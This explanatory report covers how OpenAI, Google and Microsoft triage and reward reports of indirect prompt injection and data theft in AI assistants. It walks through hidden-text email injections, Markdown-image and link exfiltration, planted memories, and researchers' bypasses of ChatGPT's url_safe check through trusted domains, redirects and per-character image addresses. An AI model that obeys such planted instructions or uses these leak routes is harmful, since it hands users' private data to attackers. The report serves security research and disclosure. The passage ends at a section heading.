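# How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft Handle Reports of Prompt Injection and Data Theft in AI Assistants

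## What does a prompt injection report describe, and what happens after it is sent?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answer questions using a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Many of them can also read a user's email and files or fetch web pages. A stranger can put instructions in an email or a web page, and an assistant that later reads the text may carry them out as if the user had typed them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Since 2023, they have kept reporting to the three companies that such hidden text can leak a user's data or plant false information in an assistant's memory. The companies fixed some of these flaws and closed other reports without a fix. Their reasons depend on a few technical distinctions and on how vulnerability reports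 are normally handled.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. In an older attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form that expects a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes them. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model receives one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it works with) and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process marks which tokens are instructions and which are data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

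Developers try to supply the missing distinction by wrapping the user's message and a fetched web page in different labels and training the model to give the user's message more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether those labels register inside the model. They trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. The passages were identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers then tested text that sounded like a user but was labeled as outside data, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text, which suggests that how a passage sounds can outweigh its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2 percent of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70 percent where it was strongest.

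*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls labels and warnings useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary. In June 2026, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, who described prompt injection as an architectural problem that is still unsolved.

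### Who is attacking whom

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to push the model past its rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes the instructions and the user is the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores job applications. A candidate can attack it without ever using it, by hiding a line in a CV that tells the model to approve the CV for interview.

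The difference matters a great deal when a vendor assesses a report. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that people confuse prompt injection, a term Willison coined, with jailbreaking, where users trick a model into saying something its maker would rather it didn't. A developer who thinks the two are the same may dismiss a report of theft from a customer as a mere embarrassment. Some attacks are hard to classify as direct or indirect. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes one that Roman Samoilenko demonstrated in April 2023. A web page added instructions to whatever a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then pasted them into ChatGPT. The attack looks direct because the instructions arrived in the user's own message, but it is indirect if judged by who wrote them, which is the better guide to who gets hurt.

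Hiding the text takes little skill. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters, and adds that a plain text file can also carry an injection.

### One email, step by step

Suppose Dana uses an assistant that can read her mailbox. On Monday a colleague emails her the code for a video meeting, TULIP-7. On Tuesday a stranger sends her what looks like a newsletter. The stranger has added white text on a white background below the last visible paragraph, instructing any assistant that reads the message to find the meeting code and include in its answer an image whose address ends with that code.

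Nothing happens until Dana asks the assistant to go over her recent mail. The software then fetches both messages and adds them to the model's input with her question. The model writes a normal summary. If the injection works, it also writes a line in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to format plain text and insert links and images. The line inserts an image from a server that the stranger runs, and the image's address ends in TULIP-7.

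To display the answer, Dana's browser must request the image from the server that holds it, and the request contains the image's full address. Web servers routinely log the addresses that visitors ask for, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. The stranger opens the log and finds TULIP-7. Dana may see a broken picture or, if the image is a single pixel, nothing.

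This is Markdown-image exfiltration. Exfiltration means moving data out to someone who should not have it, and the image address here is the exfiltration channel. The model only wrote text, and the browser connected to the stranger's server when it loaded the image, as it would for any other image.

The attack could have failed at several points. A filter might have caught the newsletter, or the model might have ignored the hidden lines. The assistant's software could have removed the image from the answer, or the browser could have refused to load pictures from unknown servers. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defenses, such as filters and training, which lower the odds of success, from deterministic ones, such as blocking the image, which stop a particular route whatever the model writes. Vendors have mostly relied on deterministic defenses. Willison listed 17 cases from April 2023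 to June 2025, across products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, and wrote that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. After such a fix, the hidden text may still steer the model, but it can't use that route to send data to the attacker.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Dana's assistant was open to data theft because it had access to private data, read content that a stranger controlled, and could cause data to leave. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The data can leave through an image, a link or a tool call, which is a request the assistant makes to another program, for instance to post a file or send a message. Microsoft also describes a one-bit channel, where an outsider learns something from whether the assistant called a tool.

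The three conditions are a quick way to judge how bad a report is. In 2023 a researcher found the image route in Microsoft's Azure AI Playground, a site for trying out models. Private data and a way out were both present, but the site had no connections yet that could bring outside content into the chat, so a stranger's text could get in only if the user put it there. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* rated the flaw only medium for that reason, though Microsoft still fixed it.

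The trifecta doesn't fully explain the danger. Fogel called it a helpful rule of thumb and said that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the three properties. That makes sense because the trifecta describes theft, and an attacker who wants to mislead a user or delete a file doesn't need to get data out.

### Four outcomes that vendors weigh differently

The mildest result is altered output, where the hidden text changes what the assistant writes, perhaps by slanting a summary or adding a false claim. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A report of altered output shows success, because the model followed the hidden instructions, but it does not necessarily show harm. Microsoft's position is that any text in a model's input is there to influence the output,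 so influence alone is not a vulnerability. It becomes one when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend.

In a leak that requires a click, the assistant prints a link whose address contains private data, and the data goes to the attacker when the user opens the link. A vendor can argue that the user had a chance to notice before clicking.

That argument doesn't apply to a leak that needs no click, as in Dana's case. The two kinds of leak can be very similar. In EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the researchers who found it first used a link, then replaced it with an image that the browser would load without a click, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

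The last outcome, a planted memory, differs from the others because it can take effect long after the user has closed the email or page. Some assistants save notes about the user and consult them in later conversations. Hidden text can add a false fact or a standing instruction to those notes, which can then affect a later conversation even if no data leaked on the day of the attack.

Researchers advertise many of the leaks as "zero-click", meaning that the victim does nothing beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Some people take the term to mean that receiving an email is enough, but usually the user still has to ask the assistant something. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes a victim who at least occasionally uses Copilot in normal work. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT with a connected Gmail account, in which the theft begins when an employee asks for a summary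 of the day's emails. Needing such a request gives little protection to someone who asks an assistant about their inbox every morning.

### From submission to publication

A researcher who finds such a flaw writes down the steps, records the result and sends both to the vendor. Microsoft takes reports through its Security Response Center (MSRC), and Google takes them through its bug-hunting site. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, a commercial platform, to run its two bug bounties, which are programs that pay outsiders for reports that meet written rules. By March 2026 the older program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

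The vendor then triages the report, deciding whether it is valid, how severe the problem is and what to do about it. Microsoft allows up to two business days for a first check and up to two weeks for staff to reproduce the attack and assess its severity, according to its guide for reporters. Google receives about 200 reports a week across all its products. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, a low-priority report may wait a couple of weeks for an answer.

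Prompt injections can be hard to reproduce because the same email can work on one try and fail on the next. When OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it required a third party's injection to succeed at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The rule gives triage staff a definite threshold to check, but it also excludes attacks that could still succeed for an attacker who keeps trying. If an email works one time in five and each try is independent, five emails give about a 67 percent chance that at least one gets through.

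At Microsoft, MSRC sends cases it rates important or critical to the product's engineers. Cases it rates low or moderate, or considers to be by design, go no further. Vendors often repair flaws in online assistants with a server-side fix, which they make on their own machines, so customers have nothing to install. A bounty team reviews the report separately, and the vendor credits the finder if they want it. Publication normally follows the repair. OpenAI (2025), in its *OpenAI CVE assignment policy*, asks researchers to keep details private while it works on a fix and offers to agree on a date for disclosure afterward.

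### Four decisions inside one answer

A vendor makes four decisions about a report, and they don't always agree, so "Microsoft fixed it" or "Google rejected it" may not describe the whole outcome.

Each vendor uses its own definition of a vulnerability and decides separately whether to fix one. At Microsoft, a flaw of moderate severity can meet the definition and still not go to the engineers. Conversely, OpenAI's policy allows for "defense-in-depth fixes", which strengthen a product but don't count as repairing an important flaw.

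At Google, a panel sets the reward according to the severity and impact of the underlying bug. The panel is not bound by the priority the report was given on arrival, so a top-priority report may earn nothing and a low-priority one may earn a substantial sum. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty also accepts reports that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability if they show a meaningful risk of abuse or harm, but it excludes jailbreaks.

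The fourth decision is whether the flaw gets a CVE, an entry with a unique number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI generally does not assign one to problems on its own servers. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, even though it had fixed that flaw on its servers. Readers can therefore learn very little about how serious a ChatGPT flaw was from the lack of a CVE.

### What the closing labels mean

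Vendors close reports with short labels, which vary between trackers. The definitions below are based on Google's answers to bug hunters, Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* and Chromium's *Life of a ChromeOS Bug*. *Life of a ChromeOS Bug* covers a different Google product but defines terms that Google's security staff also use.

| Label | What the vendor has decided | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
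| Intended behavior (also "by design" or "working as intended") | The product does what its makers meant it to do | Whether the design is safe |
| Won't fix | The report does not call for a repair of its own | Which of several reasons applies |
| Out of scope | The report falls outside the program's written rules | Whether the flaw is real |
| Duplicate | An earlier report covers the same flaw | Whether the vendor fixed the original |
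| Known issue | The vendor already had the flaw on record | Whether a repair is coming |
| Not reproducible | Staff could not make the attack work | Whether it works some of the time |

"Won't fix" needs the most careful reading because Google uses it in three cases: the product works as intended, the impact is so small that the company accepts the risk, or its own staff found the flaw first and are already working on it. A report with this label may therefore describe a flaw that Google is about to fix. The reporting platform Bugcrowd announced in *The informational revolution* that it was replacing the phrase with "Informational", which it applies to findings that its customer can reproduce but will not fix. On HackerOne, another reporting platform, the similar label "Informative" can mean an out-of-scope report, a known issue or an accepted risk, according to HackerOne's *Report states*.

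Status labels that sound like success can mislead. Microsoft marks a case "Complete" when it has shipped a fix or decided not to make one. Google's "Accepted" means that a security engineer has filed a bug with the product team, but the reward panel may still find the report out of scope, a duplicate or a description of intended behavior.

A duplicate report on Bugcrowd takes the status of the report it repeats, such as "Unresolved" (a valid flaw that still needs a fix) or "Informational". But if the vendor has already marked the earlier report as resolved and the attack still works, the new report counts as unique because the attack gets around the fix.

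Of the labels, "Not reproducible" is the weakest evidence that nothing is wrong. Chromium acknowledges that a bug given this label may be real but rare, or that the report may have lacked detail. Both are plausible with a language model, because its answers change from run to run.

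## What do the three vendors' written rules count as a vulnerability?

Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI flaws, while Google and OpenAI set out what they count as a vulnerability mainly in their bounty program rules. The comparison is a little uneven because bounty rules cover what a company will pay for, and a company may fix a flaw that it won't pay for. All three companies look mainly at what the attacker gained, and proof that hidden text steered the model is rarely enough to qualify.

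### Microsoft's AI bug bar

In August 2023, Microsoft added an AI version of its severity classification, which it calls a "bug bar". The announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, uses the term "command injection" instead of "prompt injection" because Microsoft considers getting text into a model's prompt a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. A command that made the model perform a completely different task would count, but inserting irrelevant information would not.

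Severity then depended on whom the manipulated answer reached or affected. An answer that only the attacker saw was out of scope. Microsoft assigned a higher severity if other users saw the answer directly or if it influenced decisions that affected them. Under this wording, a researcher who showed that a stranger's email had manipulated Dana's mail summary had a fair case, since Dana saw the answer directly.

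The current table is stricter. Microsoft now uses the term "prompt injection" and defines it as the ability to inject instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". Microsoft rates the flaw Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction, and Important if the same attack needs one or more clicks.

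The table also lists a third impact, in which the attacker only influences or manipulates the output, but leaves its severity blank. The severity is also blank under input perturbation, where an attacker makes small changes to a valid input so that the model gets it wrong. Microsoft's definition suggests that a report showing only this kind of influence fails at the first step because it shows no security impact, but that doesn't explain why the table lists the case. A researcher can't tell from the table whether Microsoft would rate such a report Low or reject it.

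Microsoft might instead count some of these reports as content issues, which it assesses separately and only as in or out of scope, with no severity rating. The nearest category, "information integrity", covers false or misleading content created to deceive or manipulate public understanding, which hardly describes one wrong line in one person's mail summary.

Microsoft has narrowed the bug bar in other ways. In 2023 it listed extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a type of vulnerability, but it now says this is not one. The current version also omits a 2023 category for tampering with a model during training, and Microsoft removed the matching awards from its Copilot bounty in September 2025.

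MSRC treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. An attack that leaks data without a click but rarely works could therefore be rated below Critical.

### What Microsoft pays for

The consumer version of Copilot has a standing bounty with awards from $250 to $30,000, though Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* reserves the top award for conventional flaws such as code injection. The May 2026 rules offered at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the bug bar's heading for prompt injection. A researcher who could demonstrate data theft might earn more under "information disclosure", at up to $12,000, because Microsoft pays the highest single award for which a report qualifies.

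Since February 2025, this program has also accepted Moderate-severity flaws, paying up to $1,000 for inference manipulation. The bug bar describes no Moderate case of prompt injection, so MSRC would have to use its own judgment to assign that rating.

For most prompt injection reports, the exclusions matter more than the amounts. Microsoft typically pays nothing for an injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This excludes the many reports in which researchers type something odd into their own chat and get an odd answer. The rule doesn't exclude Dana's case, because the person who wrote the email isn't the person who lost the data.

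Another exclusion covers "patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". A researcher who reports a real and severe leak can still earn nothing if Microsoft is already working on a general defense against leaks of that type. The rules do not name the patterns, so researchers cannot check for this exclusion before doing the work. Microsoft also excludes attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions. It does not define either term, though a single click on a plausible link does not seem extensive. A later section discusses whether such exclusions are justified.

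Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version that works with company mail and files, had its own bounty only from February 17 to March 18, 2026. The bounty was for participants in a hacking event and accepted only Critical and Important flaws. The highest award for information disclosure was $8,000, less than for the consumer product, although a company mailbox is probably the more valuable target.

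Microsoft can also pay for reports that fall outside its individual bounty programs, under a policy called "In Scope by Default". Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* allow an award for any vulnerability with significant impact on the company's services or customers, including one in third-party or open-source code that comes with a product. A flaw in a cloud service qualifies for a standard award if it is rated Critical or Important and leads to one of four results, which include information disclosure and spoofing. A higher award from a specialized program takes precedence. The policy widens the range of products that Microsoft pays for but doesn't change the definition of a vulnerability. A prompt injection that only alters output still has no severity rating, so it doesn't qualify for the standard award.

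Microsoft's guidelines are inconsistent about flaws the company already knows about. The eligibility criteria require that a vulnerability be unknown to Microsoft. But in the questions and answers on the same page, Microsoft promises an award to the first outside reporter of a flaw it knew about but had not yet released a fix for. This inconsistency could decide whether a researcher gets paid for reporting a leak through images, because many people have looked for such leaks in many products and Microsoft may already know about the one reported.

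Since October 20, 2026, the award has also depended on whether the report is graded "Complete", which is unrelated to the case status of the same name. Microsoft (2026) requires the first submission to include clear steps, the conditions for the attack, its impact and a reliable, minimal demonstration. A report missing any of these is graded "Not Complete", which cuts the award for a Critical flaw from $5,000 to $500 under the standard policy. Microsoft gives no figure for "reliable", so the requirement is hard to apply to attacks that work only on some tries.

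A researcher who disagrees with a decision on severity, eligibility or payment can ask Microsoft for one re-review within 30 days, and Microsoft's answer is then final. Researchers who impose a deadline for a fix forfeit the bounty.

### Google's AI reward program

Google first published reward criteria for AI bugs in October 2023 (Google, 2023) and ran them as part of its program for abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google distinguishes this from a security vulnerability, which is a loophole to fix. An abuse risk is often inherent in the feature, and the remedy is to add protections around it. Prompt injection fits this description fairly well, because an assistant that reads email must take in text from strangers.

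In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into their own program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. However, OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reported that Google's own examples of qualifying bugs include prompt injections. One is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. Another summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account.

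The two are consistent because Google excludes prompt injection as a finding in its own right but rewards some attacks that use it. Unlocking the door is a "rogue action", Google's term for an attack that changes a victim's account or data. Sending out the email summary is sensitive data exfiltration, which SecurityWeek describes as leaking sensitive information without the user's approval. Google also accepts attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment.

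Google's AI bug bounty covers only flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary web bug on a page with a Gemini button would not qualify.

Google wants researchers to report anything it considers a content issue through the product's feedback function. It argues that a reward program is the wrong format for such problems, and it asks for details of the model and the context. This may well suit a badly worded answer, but researchers who report an injection that only changes a summary can expect neither a reward nor a place in the security queue unless they also show one of the listed harms.

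Google's rewards depend on the product as well as the harm. The flagship tier includes Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. A standard tier covers products such as AI Studio and the coding agent Jules, and a third tier covers most other AI features. Reports of rogue actions earn the most, up to $20,000 for a flagship product, and bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives a cap of $5,000 for what Google calls context manipulation.

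By the time of the launch, Google had paid outside researchers more than $430,000 for reporting AI flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts the rewards from an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 at more than $400,000. If the first figure includes the second, researchers who reported flaws through the ordinary route had earned very little in two years.

Two changes Google made to related bug-reporting programs in 2026 don't affect what counts as a flaw in Gemini. SecurityWeek reported that Google cut some rewards for Chrome browser bugs to a tenth of their former size after a surge in AI-driven submissions. From October 1, Google also stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source program, where it considered most automated reports invalid. It plans an update on that program in early 2027, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding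 bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

### OpenAI's two programs

OpenAI divides reports between its Security Bug Bounty and the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March 2026. The security program covers, among other things, flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions. The safety program explicitly covers third-party prompt injection. To qualify, an attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent (an assistant that carries out tasks for the user) and make it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI gives its browser and ChatGPT Agent as examples. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* also lists the coding product Codex, Connectors, which link to outside accounts, and other ChatGPT tools. A mailbox connected to ChatGPT therefore appears to be covered.

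Only this rule requires an attack to succeed in at least half of all attempts. For other potentially harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm" and sets no minimum success rate. Flaws outside its listed categories may still earn a reward, case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and OpenAI could take discrete steps to fix them. The second condition favors reports of a specific route by which data can leak, which OpenAI can block, over reports that a model generally follows instructions in the content it reads too readily.

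Researchers who test tools connected to OpenAI's products through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside services, must follow the terms of every third party involved. OpenAI can authorize attacks only on its own products.

It is less clear which program should handle a data leak. The attacker obtains data without permission, which suggests the security program. But the assistant was allowed to read the mailbox, and it gave the data away itself. OpenAI's two teams may move a report from one program to the other depending on "scope and ownership", but they have not published a test for deciding which program a report belongs in.

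The choice could be worth a lot of money. OpenAI raised its security payouts in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. The table compares the highest base awards for a report of stolen data, assuming that Microsoft classes the theft as information disclosure.

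| Program | Highest base award |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot (May 2026 rules) | $12,000 if Critical, $6,000 if Important |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (event in early 2026) | $8,000 if Critical, $4,000 if Important |
| Microsoft, standard award | $5,000 if Critical, $2,500 if Important |
| Google, flagship and standard products | $15,000 |
| Google, other products | $10,000 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (at launch) | $7,500 |
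| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | $30,000 if critical, $100,000 if exceptional |

The figures are maximums, and a typical report earns less. OpenAI's total payment for a security report can reach $172,000 when bonuses for report quality and regular contributors are added to an exceptional award.

### One hidden instruction under three sets of rules

Suppose the stranger from the earlier example sends Dana the same newsletter four times, each with a different hidden instruction, and each time Dana only asks her assistant to summarize her mail. The first instruction makes the assistant give the wrong time for a meeting. The second makes it print a link that sends her meeting code to the stranger's server if she clicks it. The third uses an image instead, which sends the code as soon as the answer appears. The fourth makes the assistant save a false note about her for later conversations.

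The table applies each vendor's published rules to the four results. A triage team with the full report could decide differently.

| Result | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered output | Listed in the bug bar with no severity | Content issue, for product feedback | Probably out of scope without evidence of material harm |
| Leak after a click | Important | Probably data exfiltration | In scope if it works at least half the time |
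| Leak without a click | Critical | Data exfiltration | In scope if it works at least half the time |
| Planted memory | Unclear; depends on whether saving a note is a privileged action | Persistent manipulation, possibly also a rogue action | Unclear; depends on whether saving a note is a harmful action |

**Altered output.** The technique that changes a meeting time in a summary could also replace the account number in a summary of an invoice, and Dana might then pay a thief. None of the rules clearly covers this case. Microsoft's Critical and Important ratings require stolen data or a privileged action by the attacker, but here Dana makes the payment herself. A researcher might call it spoofing, which can qualify for Microsoft's standard award, but the report would still need a severity rating of Important or higher. Google rewards attacks that help with phishing, but its published description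 concerns HTML that an attacker plants persistently on Google's own sites for other users to see. OpenAI's catch-all for direct paths to user harm looks like the best fit, though OpenAI promises only to consider such reports case by case.

Microsoft has the most definite rating of the three vendors for a leak that happens after the user clicks a link. Google's description depends on whether the user approved the leak, and it is unclear whether clicking counts as approval. Dana chose to open a link, but she did not know that its address contained her meeting code, so it would be hard to argue that she approved sending it.

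OpenAI doesn't mention clicks in its rule, so the 50 percent threshold could apply to the injection alone or to the whole theft. If the hidden text gets the assistant to print the link in 60 percent of attempts and one user in five clicks on it, the injection meets the threshold, but the whole theft succeeds only 12 percent of the time and does not. Counting the injection alone seems more sensible, because OpenAI's engineers can reproduce the assistant's behavior but not Dana's.

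**Leak without a click.** All three vendors cover this case, and Microsoft gives it its top rating, Critical. That rating requires "no user interaction". Dana's request for a summary probably doesn't count as interaction, because Microsoft's examples explain the phrase as "zero click" and describe the lower rating in terms of clicks. A strict reader could still count it, but then only leaks in assistants that process mail in the background without being asked could be rated Critical.

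**Planted memory.** Microsoft does not mention memory in the bug bar. Its former category for tampering with a model would not have covered this flaw, because a saved note leaves the model unchanged. If Microsoft regards writing to Dana's memory as a privileged action on her behalf, the flaw is Critical. If it regards the note only as an influence on her future answers, the flaw falls into the row without a severity. The written rules allow both readings.

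Google comes closest to naming the problem, because its rules cover persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which includes a false note that lasts from one conversation to the next. Google also classes an attack that modifies a victim's data as a rogue action, and the note is part of the data in Dana's account. The first category pays up to $5,000, and the second pays up to $20,000 in a flagship product. Google's panel has promised to issue the highest reward possible, so the higher limit should apply if the panel agrees that the attack fits both categories.

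Under OpenAI's rules, the researcher would have to argue that saving the note is a harmful action. The success rate also raises the same difficulty as with the link. If the assistant saves the note in 60 percent of attempts and the note then affects 60 percent of later conversations, each step passes the threshold, but the whole attack succeeds only 36 percent of the time.

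## How did OpenAI respond to reports of data theft through images and links in ChatGPT?

OpenAI had no bug bounty when it received the first report of data theft through Markdown images in April 2023. It replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change. In December 2023 it began checking image addresses before ChatGPT loaded them, but researchers kept finding ways around the check over the next 20 months. OpenAI then adopted a stricter rule, which it explained in January 2026. For most of this period, the only record of what OpenAI told researchers is what the researchers published.

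### The first reports

Roman Samoilenko and Johann Rehberger independently found the flaw in spring 2023, as SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* later reported. Samoilenko devised the copy-and-paste attack, and Rehberger is a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red.

Samoilenko reported that the same hidden text sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers varied so much. It was easy to make ChatGPT attach the user's last message or a piece of code to an image address, but very difficult to get passwords or API keys (the credentials programs use to identify themselves to a service). Samoilenko described the attack as a set of tricks that exploited no vulnerability, and accepted that users should check what they paste, but still thought OpenAI shouldn't let ChatGPT reply with Markdown images at all. Samoilenko's write-up does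 not mention a report to OpenAI.

Rehberger reported the flaw on April 9. In the 2023 post *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger explained that it was about to get worse because OpenAI was introducing plugins, which let ChatGPT fetch web pages and use outside services. An attacker no longer needed the user to paste anything. In Rehberger's demonstration, a web page took over a chat and sent the page's owner a summary of the conversation, including a phrase the user had typed earlier. Another injection made ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin.

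Rehberger pointed out to OpenAI that plugins let the attack work remotely. After further discussion, OpenAI answered that image markdown injection was a feature and that it planned no changes. Rehberger's account of this exchange is the only one that exists.

Rehberger objected only to ChatGPT loading image addresses that the model had just composed, with no check for whether they contained the user's data. OpenAI's position had some merit, since people wanted ChatGPT to show pictures and the browser was loading them normally. But OpenAI could have blocked those addresses and kept most ordinary pictures, as it roughly did later. Microsoft had the same flaw in Bing Chat and generally blocked outside images there in May 2023.

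Later that year OpenAI added Custom Instructions, text that ChatGPT attaches to every message. Rehberger showed that an attacker who changed this text could receive a summary of each exchange from then on. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* argued that a fix in April would have been easy, and that each new plugin that relied on displaying images made a later fix harder. The prediction was reasonable, because developers complained that their products had stopped working when OpenAI restricted images.

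### The url_safe check

The theft still worked when Rehberger demonstrated it live on a consenting victim in December 2023, but it failed the next day. Rehberger looked at the web traffic and found that ChatGPT's web app now sent each image address to an OpenAI service called url_safe before displaying the image. If the service returned "false", the browser did not contact the image's server.

Other vendors had used a Content-Security-Policy, a list that a website sends to the browser to limit which servers the browser may load from, and which anyone can inspect. OpenAI instead ran its check on its own servers, where it could watch for patterns of attack but outsiders could not see the rule. The web app had to request this check, so OpenAI had to add the request separately to every other app. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found that the iPhone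 app was still open to the original attack. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a short note on Rehberger's post, Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and expected a creative attacker to get past it.

Rehberger already had a partial way around it. An attacker could assign a different address to each letter and digit, then make ChatGPT load the addresses one after another to spell out a secret. Nine of the 36 addresses loaded, and Rehberger could not see why some worked, such as the one for "a", while others, such as the one for "d", did not. The nine were enough to send the word "hi", though the method was slow and a user might notice the row of images.

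The security company Imperva later worked out much of the rule by sending test addresses to the service. According to Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, url_safe approved any address that already appeared in text the user had supplied, including Custom Instructions. This was sensible because an address that existed before the model read the secret can't have the secret added to it. But the service only checked whether the address matched some part of that text, so it also approved the first part of a longer address. An attacker could supply one long address and infer a character of the secret from where the model cut the address short.

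Imperva also found that the check allowed some exceptions. It accepted bare domain names, perhaps because an attacker would have to buy a new one for each possible message. It also accepted any subdomain of Google's domain and any path on OpenAI's own domain. Imperva warned that an open redirect (a page that forwards visitors to any address) on one of these domains might defeat the check. Still, it judged that stealing large amounts of data unnoticed had become significantly harder.

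OpenAI gave developers a partial explanation on its forum. In *How I Solved the GPT Image Display Glitch*, a developer reported that character portraits had vanished from a custom GPT, a user-configured version of ChatGPT. After testing, the developer concluded that an image appeared only if its link had been in an earlier prompt, which matches Imperva's finding. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick, listed addresses that the model builds or completes itself among the "known edge cases that don't work well". Such addresses can carry stolen data, but the reply did not mention security. Two developers answered that ChatGPT was removing images even when they supplied the full address.

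### The trouble with trusted domains

Rehberger reported several bypasses to OpenAI in October 2024. They relied on domains that url_safe always approved, including windows.net, which Microsoft uses to host its customers' files. Anyone can open a storage account there and read the log of requests to it, so an attacker could receive stolen data at an address that OpenAI trusted. Rehberger found that apache.org had a similar problem.

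Some of the bypasses still worked in 2025 and could do more damage by then. ChatGPT had begun adding material from a user's past conversations to the model's input, so hidden text could reach old chats. Rehberger demonstrated this with a malicious PDF. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that Rehberger asked OpenAI for updates several times in the month before publication and received none. Rehberger published anyway, leaving out the text of the injection, and urged OpenAI to publish its list of safe domains and let business customers change it. Again, the researcher's account is the only one. In OpenAI's favor, Rehberger also reports that the url_safe check was no longer visible in the browser, which suggested that OpenAI was working on it.

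The security company Tenable found another bypass through bing.com, also an approved domain. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the listed sites. An attacker whose site appeared in Bing could therefore give ChatGPT a bing.com link that led to the attacker's server.

Tenable contacted OpenAI on December 10, 2024. OpenAI asked for the report the same day and confirmed receiving it. On January 3, 2025, OpenAI added another person to the email thread. Tenable recorded nothing further from OpenAI, though it asked for an update five more times between January 12 and March 4. Tenable then published *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (TRA-2025-06) with the flaw unresolved. This timeline comes from Tenable and includes no reason for the delay.

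Tenable rated the flaw Medium even though it reopened a way to steal data without a click. The rating may reflect that an attacker needs both the bypass and a prompt injection that the model follows. Tenable's summary also emphasized phishing and malicious pages more than stolen conversations.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025, stopping the attacks Rehberger had shown at Black Hat Europe 2024 and in a later series of posts. This was about ten months after the October 2024 report and 28 months after the first one. In November, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Tenable had disclosed seven ChatGPT flaws and attack techniques, some of which could expose users' memories and chat histories. OpenAI had addressed some of them by then.

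### Loading only addresses that are already public

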